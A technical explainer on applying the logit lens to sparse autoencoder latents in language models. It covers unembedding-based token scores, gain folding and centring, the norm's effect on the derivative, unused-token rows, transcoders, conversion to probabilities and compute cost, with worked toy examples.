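# Using the logit lens and token set enrichment to find what sparse autoencoder latents promote or suppress

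## The residual stream, the unembedding matrix and sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Training gives latents numbers but no names, so anyone who wants to use one has to work out what it represents. The usual way is to collect passages on which the latent is active and look for what they share. The logit lens takes less compute and needs no text. Applied to a single latent, it uses one matrix multiplication to give every token in the model's vocabulary a score, which estimates how much more or less likely the latent makes that token as the next one. Token set enrichment analysis, a test derived from bioinformatics, then checks whether a group of tokens, such as digits or past-tense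 verbs, is concentrated at one end of the scores.

### From tokens to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, word pieces and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 50,257 of them. A leading space is part of the token, so " cat" and "cat" are separate entries with separate scores. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and, at each position, assigns every vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token.

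In between, the model keeps one vector per position. The vector starts out as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of learned numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). Every layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through linear maps and add their outputs back, and whatever a layer has added stays there unless a later layer removes it. With $a_l$ for the attention output of layer $l$ and $m_l$ for the MLP output, the last state is

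$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_l (a_l + m_l).$$

Two operations turn this vector into scores. The first is a final normalisation. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square. The second operation is multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token:

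$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_{\text{final}}).$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, so it is large when the two point the same way. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising one token's logit by 1, with the others fixed, multiplies its odds against any other token by $e$, or about 2.7.

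The residual stream is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, so (normalisation aside) the logits are also a sum, with one term for each thing that any component added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum in full, and everything that follows depends on it. For example, a toy model could have a two-number residual stream, one layer and three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are (1, 1) for " cat", (1, 0) for " dog" and (0, −1) for " of".

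| Source | Vector added | " cat" | " dog" | " of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| MLP | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Softmax gives " cat" 72%, " dog" 27% and " of" 1%. Without the attention row, the logits would be 1, 2 and 1, and " dog" would lead with 58%. The attention row is the attention block's direct effect on the logits. The block can also have an indirect effect, because the MLP comes after attention and takes the sum as input. Without the attention output, the MLP might have added something other than (1, −1). The logit lens estimates only the direct effect, which can be calculated from the weights alone, up to the normalisation. Finding an indirect effect requires running the rest of the model.

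Normalisation complicates the sum slightly, because the divisor depends on the whole vector rather than on one component. Ferrando and colleagues describe the standard workaround, which is to treat the divisor as a constant so that LayerNorm becomes a linear map plus a shift.

The name "unembedding" can mislead, because one should not expect $W_U$ to undo the embedding when the model has to output the next token rather than repeat the current one. This applies both to models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2, which use the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens, and to models with two separate matrices, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Elhage and colleagues point out that the direct path from embedding to unembedding tends to capture which token follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

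### The two directions of a latent

The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single MLP neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition: the model represents more things than it has neurons, and gives each thing its own direction across many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Two equations define it:

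$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It takes the dot product of the activation $x$ with the encoder direction $e_i$ of latent $i$, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result, $f_i(x)$, is the latent's activation. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds $x$ by multiplying each active latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by that latent's activation and adding up the results.

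*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic training loss as $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i |f_i(x)|$. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activation, so a larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active latents but a less accurate reconstruction. Several newer designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero. The decoder equation has the same form in all of them, and the decoder is the only part of the SAE that the logit lens uses. A commonly used set of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B has 16,384 latents per layer, and one for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the remaining error, $x-\hat{x}$, is not attributed to any latent.

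A latent needs separate encoder and decoder directions because, with more latents than dimensions, the decoder directions have to overlap, and the encoder has to tell overlapping latents apart. Suppose $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and only latent 2 is active, at strength 1, so that $x = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the encoder used $d_1$ to detect latent 1, the dot product would be 0.8, and latent 1 would activate strongly when it should be inactive. The encoder direction $e_1 = (1, -1.33)$ avoids this because its dot product is 1 with $d_1$ and about 0 with $d_2$, but its cosine similarity with $d_1$ is only 0.6.

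In real SAEs, a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between them. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In those for Llama 3.1 8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout. They conclude that a latent is a pair of directions, an encoder direction that reads from the residual stream and a decoder direction that writes to it. Either may be interpretable without the other, they argue. Similarly, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting part and the decoder as the generating part.

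There are two questions to ask about a latent: when it is active, and what it does to the output. Passages of activating text answer the first, and token scores, computed from $d_i$, give evidence on the second. Bricken and colleagues listed the two as separate requirements for a useful dictionary and added that the answers should be consistent with each other, which needs to be checked. Because the two can differ, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the latent's top tokens match the text that activates it, and the output score measures how well they match its effect on what the model generates. Latents with high output scores were much better at steering the model, while latents with high input scores were relatively poor at it, even when they looked relevant to the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*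 (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which interventions on latents had effects that the activating contexts did not predict. A label written from activating text alone can therefore be wrong about what the latent does to the output.

### From whole states to single latents

The logit lens is older than SAEs for language models and was first applied to whole residual stream states. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took the vector at successive points in the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 and passed each one directly through the model's output step. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes this formally as setting the updates of all later layers to zero, so that the lens returns $W_U\,\text{norm}(x_l)$ for a state $x_l$. *MicroLens* (November 2026) still defines the logit lens as the final normalisation plus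 the unembedding.

The intermediate results mostly made sense. Part-way through the network, the top continuation of "GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million", but the model finally predicted a comma, while the text had "billion". Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes simple guesses of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the eventual top token usually ranked high already. There were exceptions, such as a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", where the second "plasma" reached the top only in the last few layers.

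A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, but the logit lens would then return meaningless results. Trained models tend not to do this, and nostalgebraist offered two reasons why. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily learn to leave the vector mostly unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and the lens does poorly on some models and in many early layers.

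The next step was to apply the same projection to single vectors inside the MLP. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the MLP as a sum,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, each key $k_i$ detects a pattern in the input and each value $v_i$ is the vector that the MLP adds when it finds the pattern. This is the SAE equation with other letters, except that the keys and values are the model's own weights and not a separate network's. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two on a standard set of benchmarks and found their scores in a similar range. What Geva and colleagues learned about value vectors is therefore a reasonable guide to latents.

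"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For 160 randomly chosen keys, graduate students examined the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The researchers also multiplied each value by the output embedding matrix and ranked the vocabulary to see which tokens the value promoted. In one pair from layer 15, a passage ending in "owing in large" activates the key, and the value's top token is "part". Of the 50 passages that activated this key most strongly, 92% continued with "part". The pattern in the text differs from the token that the value promotes, so a label based on only one of them would miss the other.

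Such matches were rare across the whole model. Geva and colleagues counted how often a value's top token was the token that came next in the passage that activated its key most strongly. The rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and then rose to 3.5%. A match requires one exact token from a vocabulary of about 268,000, so random guessing would match about 0.0004% of the time. They suggest the rate is near zero in the lower layers because those layers do not work in the same space as the output embedding, though other explanations are possible. If so, the projection is the wrong tool for those layers.

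*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows how one value vector changes the output probabilities. Leaving normalisation aside, adding $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream multiplies the probability of token $w$ by $\exp(m_i\, u_w \cdot v_i)$, where $u_w$ is the token's row in the output matrix, and softmax then rescales the results to sum to 1. The static score $u_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, while the coefficient $m_i$ depends on the input and is the same for every token. A positive coefficient scales the scores without reordering them, so one ranking of tokens describes the vector in every context where the coefficient is positive. SAE activations are never negative, so the same holds for latents.

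Human annotators then checked whether the rankings were meaningful. They looked at the top 30 tokens of each vector and marked those that fitted a concept shared by at least four of the 30. Some lists had a very clear theme, such as one with "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of top tokens fitted a concept, and in GPT-2, 37% did. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, annotators still matched 22.7% and 16% of the top tokens to a concept, respectively. Because people find themes even in noise, a top-token list that looks coherent is weaker evidence than it seems.

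In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the projection to SAE latents and displayed each latent's activating text beside its downstream effects on the logits. Their model had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. Their first detailed example, A/1/3450, is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5.

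*Towards Monosemanticity* computes token scores for its Arabic-script latent by multiplying the decoder direction by the MLP's output matrix, then by a linear approximation of the normalisation, then by the unembedding. The first step is needed because this SAE was trained on the neurons inside the MLP, one step before the residual stream. A histogram of the scores has a large hump at zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The smaller hump contains Arabic characters and fragments of them, including \xd8 and \xd9, the first bytes of many Arabic characters that the tokeniser splits in two. The SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations, without access to the model's outputs, so the smaller hump is separate evidence that the latent reflects something the model uses as well as a pattern in the data.

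The researchers also tested the latent's effect by changing its activation, because scores can overstate an effect. The contribution might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, other latents might already rule out the same tokens, or the approximation of the normalisation might be poor. When they set the latent's activation to zero and ran the rest of the model, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while a full stop, which other scripts share, became easier to predict. They also fixed the activation at its highest observed value and had the model continue the prefix "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". The generated text changed in a way consistent with interpreting the latent as one for Arabic.

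This case is unusually easy to interpret. The researchers chose the latent because a program can easily identify Arabic script from its Unicode blocks. The model also has only one layer, so only the output step follows the MLP, and the latent's direct effect is almost its whole effect. In a model with dozens of layers, the direct effect may be only a small part of the total.

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (March 2024), Bloom and Lin applied the method to a deeper model, using latents from layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They sorted the latents by the shape of their score distributions and added the enrichment test for token sets.

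Analysis of a single latent now follows a fixed order. The analyst first uses the decoder direction to compute a score for every token, then reads the tokens at both ends of the ranking and looks at the shape of the score distribution. If the latent's layer is too early for the scores to be reliable, the analyst corrects them. The analyst then tests the ranking against token sets chosen in advance, and changes the latent's activation to check whether the output changes as the scores predict. Writing the label is the last step.

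## Computing a latent's score for every token

The token scores of latent $i$ are the vector $s_i = W_U d_i$, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. To see where the formula comes from, take an SAE trained on the residual stream after layer $l$, and put its decoder equation in place of the state at that layer:

$$x_{\text{final}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon + \sum_{k>l} (a_k + m_k).$$

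Here $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error and the last sum is everything that later layers add. The model then applies its final norm. For RMSNorm this is $\gamma \odot x / r$, where $r$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ is a learned gain with one number per dimension, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $r$ and the later layers' outputs stay fixed, the logits are linear in $f_i$, and latent $i$ contributes

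$$\frac{f_i}{r}\, W_U(\gamma \odot d_i).$$

The factor $f_i/r$ only rescales the scores, like the coefficient of an MLP value vector, and the rest depends only on the weights. Dropping this factor and absorbing $\gamma$ into $W_U$ leaves $W_U d_i$.

Holding the later layers fixed discards every indirect effect. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) gives the full derivative as $W_U$ times a product of factors $(I + J)$, one for each later attention or MLP block, times $d_i$. Each $J$ is that block's linear response to a small change in its input. The static score keeps only the identity $I$ from each factor.

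A toy model with three dimensions and five tokens illustrates most of the possible cases. The latent's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the rows of $W_U$ already include the gain.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (2, 1, 0) | 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 | 2.0 |
| " dog" | (1, 2, 0) | 0.6 + 1.6 + 0 | 2.2 |
| " the" | (1, 0, 3) | 0.6 + 0 + 0 | 0.6 |
| "7" | (−1, 0, 1) | −0.6 + 0 + 0 | −0.6 |
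| " of" | (0, −1, 2) | 0 − 0.8 + 0 | −0.8 |

The row for " the" has a large third entry, but the latent writes nothing in that dimension, so the entry adds nothing to the score. At a position where the latent's activation is 3 and $r$ is 2, the latent adds 3/2 × 2.2 = 3.3 to the logit of " dog".

### The gain and two kinds of centring

Folding in the gain means multiplying column $j$ of $W_U$ by $\gamma_j$ once, before computing anything else. This is exact, and leaving out the gain can change the ranking. Suppose the rows above were the raw ones and the gain were (2, 0.5, 1). The score of " cat" would be 2.8 and that of " dog" 2.0, reversing their order. TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability work, folds in the gain by default when it loads a model, and the notes to its code, *further comments*, include the algebra. LayerNorm also has a learned bias, which adds the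 same vector of logits at every position whatever the latents do. Because it doesn't belong to any latent, the scores should leave it out.

Two different operations go by the name of centring, and only one of them can reorder the tokens.

One correction applies to models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so the output never depends on a vector's component along (1, 1, ..., 1). A decoder direction $d_i$ may still have such a component, and the plain product $W_U d_i$ would count it. Subtracting the mean of $d_i$ from each of its entries removes it. In the toy example the mean is 0.467, the direction becomes (0.133, 0.333, −0.467), and the scores become 0.6, 0.8, −1.27, −0.6 and −1.27. The token " the" drops from third place to a tie for last. The toy example exaggerates the effect because the correction removes one of only three dimensions, whereas GPT-2 small has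 768, but the correction takes almost no compute. It would be a mistake for Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1, which use RMSNorm, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens has switches for turning off the centring and the bias when the model uses RMSNorm.

The other kind of centring works across the vocabulary. It subtracts the average row of $W_U$ from every row, which subtracts a latent's mean score from all its scores. TransformerLens does this by default too, because a component that adds the same amount to every logit would otherwise mislead people. The probabilities, the ranking and the gap between any two tokens' scores stay the same, but the signs can change. The mean of the five toy scores is 0.68, and after centring they are 1.32, 1.52, −0.08, −1.28 and −1.48, so the score of " the" has gone from positive to slightly negative.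 Two people who load the same latent with different settings can therefore disagree about whether it "promotes" a token whose score is near zero.

Using the difference between two tokens' scores avoids the problem. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits logit-lens scores into contributions from features of the unembedding rows, plus an offset from the average row. The offset is the same for every token, so it cancels when you subtract one token's score from another's.

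### Normalising each latent

Practice differs on whether to normalise $d_i$ before multiplying. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* uses the decoder direction as it is. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* and Liu and Deng first pass it through the model's final norm, as if it were a whole residual stream state. With RMSNorm, and with $W_U$ standing for the matrix that includes the gain, this gives

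$$W_U \frac{d_i}{r(d_i)} = \frac{s_i}{r(d_i)},$$

where $r(d_i)$ is the root mean square of the direction's entries. That is a single positive number, so every score of the latent changes by the same factor and the ranking stays exactly as it was. The toy direction has a root mean square of 0.577, and the five scores become 3.46, 3.81, 1.04, −1.04 and −1.39. The top-20 token lists that *SAEs Are Good for Steering* computes for Gemma 2 would be identical without the division.

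Passing a decoder direction through the complete LayerNorm also adds the LayerNorm bias, which, once unembedded, shifts each token's score by a different amount. This can reorder the list, and it pulls every latent's list towards the same tokens. On GPT-2, one should centre and rescale the direction without adding the bias.

Normalisation matters for any measure that depends on the size of the scores. A direction of length 1 in 768 dimensions has a root mean square of 1/27.7, so normalising multiplies its scores by 27.7. Liu and Deng measure how concentrated a latent's scores are by taking the entropy of the softmax of its top 100 scores. They report that without RMSNorm, the entropies cluster near the maximum, with a few extreme outliers. This is expected, because the softmax of a hundred small numbers is nearly uniform.

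The length of $d_i$ also matters when comparing latents, for instance to find the one that most promotes " dog". Doubling $d_i$ and halving the activation $f_i$ leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged but doubles the raw score. Many SAEs prevent this rescaling by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. For other SAEs, the analyst can either normalise the decoder directions or multiply each score by a typical activation of the latent. The second option is closer to what the latent contributes in real text, but it requires activation data.

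Liu and Deng tested how much this kind of normalisation changes a ranking across latents. They computed how strongly latents attract attention from one another in the next layer of Gemma 2 9B, with and without the norm, for 128 attention heads in eight layers. The average rank correlation between the two versions was between 0.88 and 0.985. This is high, but it is for attention scores rather than token scores, so it is only indirect evidence about ranking latents by their score for a token. Ranking tokens within one latent of an RMSNorm model doesn't require such evidence, because the effect of the norm can be worked out algebraically.

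Even directions of equal length can have scores of very different sizes, because the output matrix amplifies some directions of the activation space more than others (Xiao and Wilson, 2026, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*). Xiao and Wilson give the example of a matrix that multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. A latent along the second direction would have scores a hundredth the size of those for a latent along the first. A latent with small scores therefore has a weak direct effect on the logits, but its tokens can still be clearly ordered, so the top ones are not necessarily arbitrary.

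### The derivative at a real activation

The formula so far treats $r$ as a constant, but adding $d_i$ to the residual stream also changes the length of the vector, and so changes $r$. Let $x$ be the final state, let $w_t$ be the row for token $t$, and write the logit as $z_t = w_t \cdot x / r$. Since $r^2 = \|x\|^2/n$ in $n$ dimensions, increasing $f_i$ changes $r$ at the rate $x \cdot d_i/(nr)$. The quotient rule then gives

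$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial f_i} = \frac{s_{i,t}}{r} - \frac{x \cdot d_i}{\|x\|^2}\, z_t.$$

This still holds the later layers fixed. The first term is the static score divided by $r$. When $x \cdot d_i$ is positive, the second term pulls every logit towards zero in proportion to its current value, which flattens the distribution like a higher sampling temperature. The second term depends on $x$, so it can't be calculated from the weights alone. For LayerNorm, the same equation applies after subtracting the mean from $x$ and from $d_i$, with $z_t$ taken before the bias.

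In the toy model, if $x = (1, 2, 2)$, then $\|x\| = 3$ and $r = 1.73$. The logits are 2.31 for " cat", 2.89 for " dog", 4.04 for " the", 0.58 for "7" and 1.15 for " of".

| Token | Static score ÷ $r$ | Norm term | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | 1.15 | −0.56 | 0.59 |
| " dog" | 1.27 | −0.71 | 0.56 |
| " the" | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.64 |
| "7" | −0.35 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| " of" | −0.46 | −0.28 | −0.74 |

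Here " cat" overtakes " dog", and the logit of " the" falls even though its static score is positive. The example is extreme because the cosine between $x$ and the latent's direction is 0.73, while two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.04. An active latent overlaps with $x$ more than a random direction would, since $x$ already contains $f_i d_i$, but it is usually one contribution among many. The equation agrees with the rule of thumb in *further comments* that one can mostly treat the divisor as constant, but not for a component that makes up a good fraction of the residual stream's length.

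The error from holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed has been measured in trained models for attention heads, but not in the same way for latents. Researchers often hold the divisor fixed to estimate a head's effect on the logits, a method called direct logit attribution. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared this estimate with the measured direct effect of each head, both in GPT-2 small and in versions of it without LayerNorm. The two differed in the ordinary model but matched in the versions without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm accounts for the gap.

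The same work discusses entropy neurons, which regulate the model's confidence by writing to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The static scores of such a direction are therefore all near zero, so the first term of the equation vanishes and the whole direct effect comes through the norm. Lengthening the vector shrinks the logits and flattens the distribution. A latent could work the same way, so near-zero token scores are not enough to show that it has no effect on the output, even before considering later layers.

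Some models apply a softcap after the unembedding, a nonlinear function that compresses large logits. He and colleagues left two Gemma 4 models out of their main comparison for this reason. A common form is $c \tanh(z/c)$, whose slope is 1 at zero and falls as the logit moves away from zero. With $c = 30$, the slope at a logit of 20 is 0.66, so a small increase in the logit before the cap raises the final logit about two thirds as much as it would for a token at zero. The score still has the right sign for the logit before the cap, but the size of the final change also depends on the token's starting logit. Two tokens with nearly equal scores can therefore rank in the opposite order when compared by their final change.

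A latent's effect on the logits also varies with context when people run the whole model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same latent in many contexts and found that a single consistent direction of change in the logits was rare. The static calculation gives one direction per latent, so it can at best describe a component those changes share.

### Unused tokens and long rows

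A token's score is the length of its row in $W_U$ times the length of $d_i$ times the cosine of the angle between them. A token with an unusually long row will therefore appear near the top or bottom of many latents' lists, whether or not it is related to them. Suppose the toy vocabulary had a sixth token, a leftover string that never occurs in text, with the row (6, −1, 9). Its score would be 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8, the highest in the vocabulary, even though its cosine with the latent's direction is only 0.26, compared with 0.98 for " dog".

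Some models pad the vocabulary to a convenient size with entries that no text can produce, and a tokenizer can contain strings that never appeared in training. The unembedding rows for these tokens got little useful training signal, so a high score for one of them is not evidence of what the latent does. The simplest treatment is to compute the length of every row, look at the longest ones, and drop those that the tokenizer never produces. An analyst should make this list once per model and use it for every latent, because choosing tokens separately for each latent makes it easy to delete whichever ones don't fit a neat interpretation. Dropping tokens doesn't change the other tokens' scores, but it changes the average row, so it should come before any centring across the vocabulary.

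Dividing every score by the length of the token's row is more drastic. It ranks tokens by cosine, and in the toy example it would put the leftover string well below " cat" and " dog". He et al. do something similar when they fit their features. They subtract the average row, divide each row by its remaining length, and restore the length afterwards. Token scores should also include the length, because if a common token has a long row, the model raises its logit more for the same push. Cosines leave out that difference, but they are useful as a second column to show which tokens rank high only because their rows are long.

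Frequent words can cause similar trouble without being errors. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to vectors that represent whole texts, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The top tokens were mostly common ones with little meaning, regardless of the text. They then worked out which hidden state would make the model predict each token at its average frequency. They removed one singular direction of the unembedding matrix at a time (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the matrix amplifies them) and looked at the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens. Those logits depended mainly on the most and least amplified directions. Filtering out both groups made the vectors better representations of meaning.

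The evidence for this filtering comes from text embeddings and does not carry over directly to latents. An embedding is meant to capture the content of a text, so " the" is noise in it, but a latent's main effect may be to promote " the". If the filter removes the parts of $d_i$ that affect common words, it will hide what such a latent does. When common words crowd the top of the ordinary list, a filtered list can be worth looking at beside it, but the filtered list is no longer an estimate of the latent's effect on the logits.

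### MLP outputs, attention outputs and transcoders

The formula applies only when $d_i$ is a vector that the model adds to the residual stream. If the SAE was trained on activations from elsewhere in the model, $d_i$ may first have to be multiplied by another matrix.

For an SAE on an MLP's output, $s_i = W_U d_i$ usually still holds, because the model adds that output directly to the residual stream. Gemma 2 applies another RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it, so if the SAE works on the output before that norm, the analyst has to multiply $d_i$ by the norm's gain first. For an SAE on the neurons inside the MLP, like the one behind the Arabic-script latent, the analyst has to multiply $d_i$ by the MLP's output matrix before applying $W_U$, which gives $s_i = W_U W_{\text{out}} d_i$.

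Attention has the same two cases. Each head produces a short vector, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns the heads' vectors, joined end to end, into the block's contribution to the residual stream. The ordinary formula applies to an SAE trained after $W_O$, while the scores for one trained before it are $W_U W_O d_i$. It is easy to leave out $W_O$ by mistake in GPT-2 small, because its 12 heads of 64 dimensions each give a joined vector of 768 entries, the same size as the residual stream. The program then runs without an error but returns meaningless scores.

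A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that a sum of sparse latents can replace the MLP. Its decoder directions are in the MLP's output space, so $W_U d_i$ applies to them without change. Its encoder directions are in the MLP's input space, so there is less reason than in an SAE to expect a latent's encoder and decoder directions to be similar. Cross-layer transcoders give each latent a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. The direct effects of these directions add up, so one can sum the directions and multiply by $W_U$ once.

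The scores also mean something slightly different in each case. A latent on an MLP's output, or in a transcoder, describes something that the MLP has just added, while a latent on the residual stream describes something in the running total that may have been there since the first layer. Both can have the same scores, but only the first kind shows the step where the model began to promote those tokens.

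### From scores to probabilities

Scores are changes in logits, while what people usually want to know is which tokens become more likely. Let $\alpha$ be the size of the push, so that each logit changes from $z_t$ to $z_t + \alpha s_t$. The log probability of token $t$ is

$$\log p_t = z_t + \alpha s_t - \log \sum_u e^{z_u + \alpha s_u}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to any one logit is that token's probability, a standard fact that *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses in its own proofs. By the chain rule,

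$$\frac{d \log p_t}{d\alpha} = s_t - \sum_u p_u s_u.$$

A token becomes more likely if its score is above the average score, where the average weights each token by its current probability. A positive score is neither necessary nor sufficient. Because these probabilities depend on context, the same latent can make a token more likely in one context and less likely in another, even if the scores stay the same and later layers have no effect.

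The toy latent can lower or raise the probability of " the", depending on the context. If all five tokens are equally likely, the average score is 0.68, and the probability of " the" falls because its score is 0.6. In a context that gives the tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.21, and the probability of " the" rises.

| Token | Score | Rate at equal probabilities | Probability in context | Rate in context |
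|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | 2.0 | +1.32 | 0.05 | +1.79 |
| " dog" | 2.2 | +1.52 | 0.05 | +1.99 |
| " the" | 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.5 | +0.39 |
| "7" | −0.6 | −1.28 | 0.1 | −0.81 |
| " of" | −0.8 | −1.48 | 0.3 | −1.01 |

In the second context, the model already expects " the" or " of". The latent lowers the probability of " of", and " the" gains part of what " of" loses. The rates at equal probabilities equal the scores centred across the vocabulary, because centring treats every token as equally likely. That is never true in practice, and nearly all of the 50,257 tokens in the average have no chance of coming next. To find out whether a latent promotes a token with a middling score in the text that activates the latent, one should weight the average by the probabilities the model assigns in that text.

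As long as the scores describe the whole effect, the token with the highest score becomes more likely in any context and the token with the lowest becomes less likely, because the average always lies between their scores. Tokens far out in either tail are nearly as predictable, which is a good reason to label latents from the ends of the list rather than the middle.

The rates hold for a small push, but a larger one can reverse their sign. The exponential rule that Geva, Caciularu and colleagues gave for MLP value vectors holds for a push of any size, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes it for steering in general. As $\alpha$ grows, " cat" and " dog" take up more of the probability, which raises the average score. In the second context, the average reaches 0.6 when $\alpha$ is about 0.45. At that point " the" has risen from 50% to about 55%. It then declines, and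 at $\alpha = 1$ it is at 47%, below where it started. Someone who tested the latent only with a strong push would therefore conclude that it suppresses " the" in this context, even though a weak push promotes it.

Comparisons between two tokens are more stable. The log odds of " dog" against " cat" change by $\alpha(2.2 - 2.0)$ in every context, so $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the odds by 1.22 regardless of the other three tokens' logits. But *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) cautions that probabilities can vary a great deal while particular logit differences stay constant, because each probability also depends on the other logits. The paper therefore measures steering by the change in the whole distribution.

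The scores can also be used to estimate how much a push changes the whole next-token distribution. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* derives an exact formula for this change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small push, the leading term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2$ times the variance of the scores, weighted by each token's probability. The toy latent's scores have a variance of 1.58 at equal probabilities and 0.81 in the second context, so the same small push changes the second distribution about half as much. If all the likely tokens in a context had the same score, the latent would barely change the distribution, however large that score was.

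### The cost

Scoring one latent of GPT-2 small takes 50,257 × 768 multiply-adds, or about 39 million. For an SAE with 24,576 latents the total is

$$50{,}257 \times 24{,}576 \times 768 \approx 9.5 \times 10^{11}$$

per layer. That is about as much arithmetic as running GPT-2 small itself on 8,000 tokens of text, whereas collecting good activating passages for every latent can take millions. A graphics processor that manages $10^{13}$ multiply-adds a second would finish a layer in about a tenth of a second.

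Storage is the tighter limit. The full table for one layer has 1.2 billion scores and takes 4.9 gigabytes at four bytes each, but there is no need to keep it. One can process a thousand latents at a time and save only the highest and lowest few dozen tokens for each, along with the mean, the spread and any other summary statistics. One can then recompute the full list for a single latent when a test needs it.

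## Reading the top tokens and the shape of the score distribution

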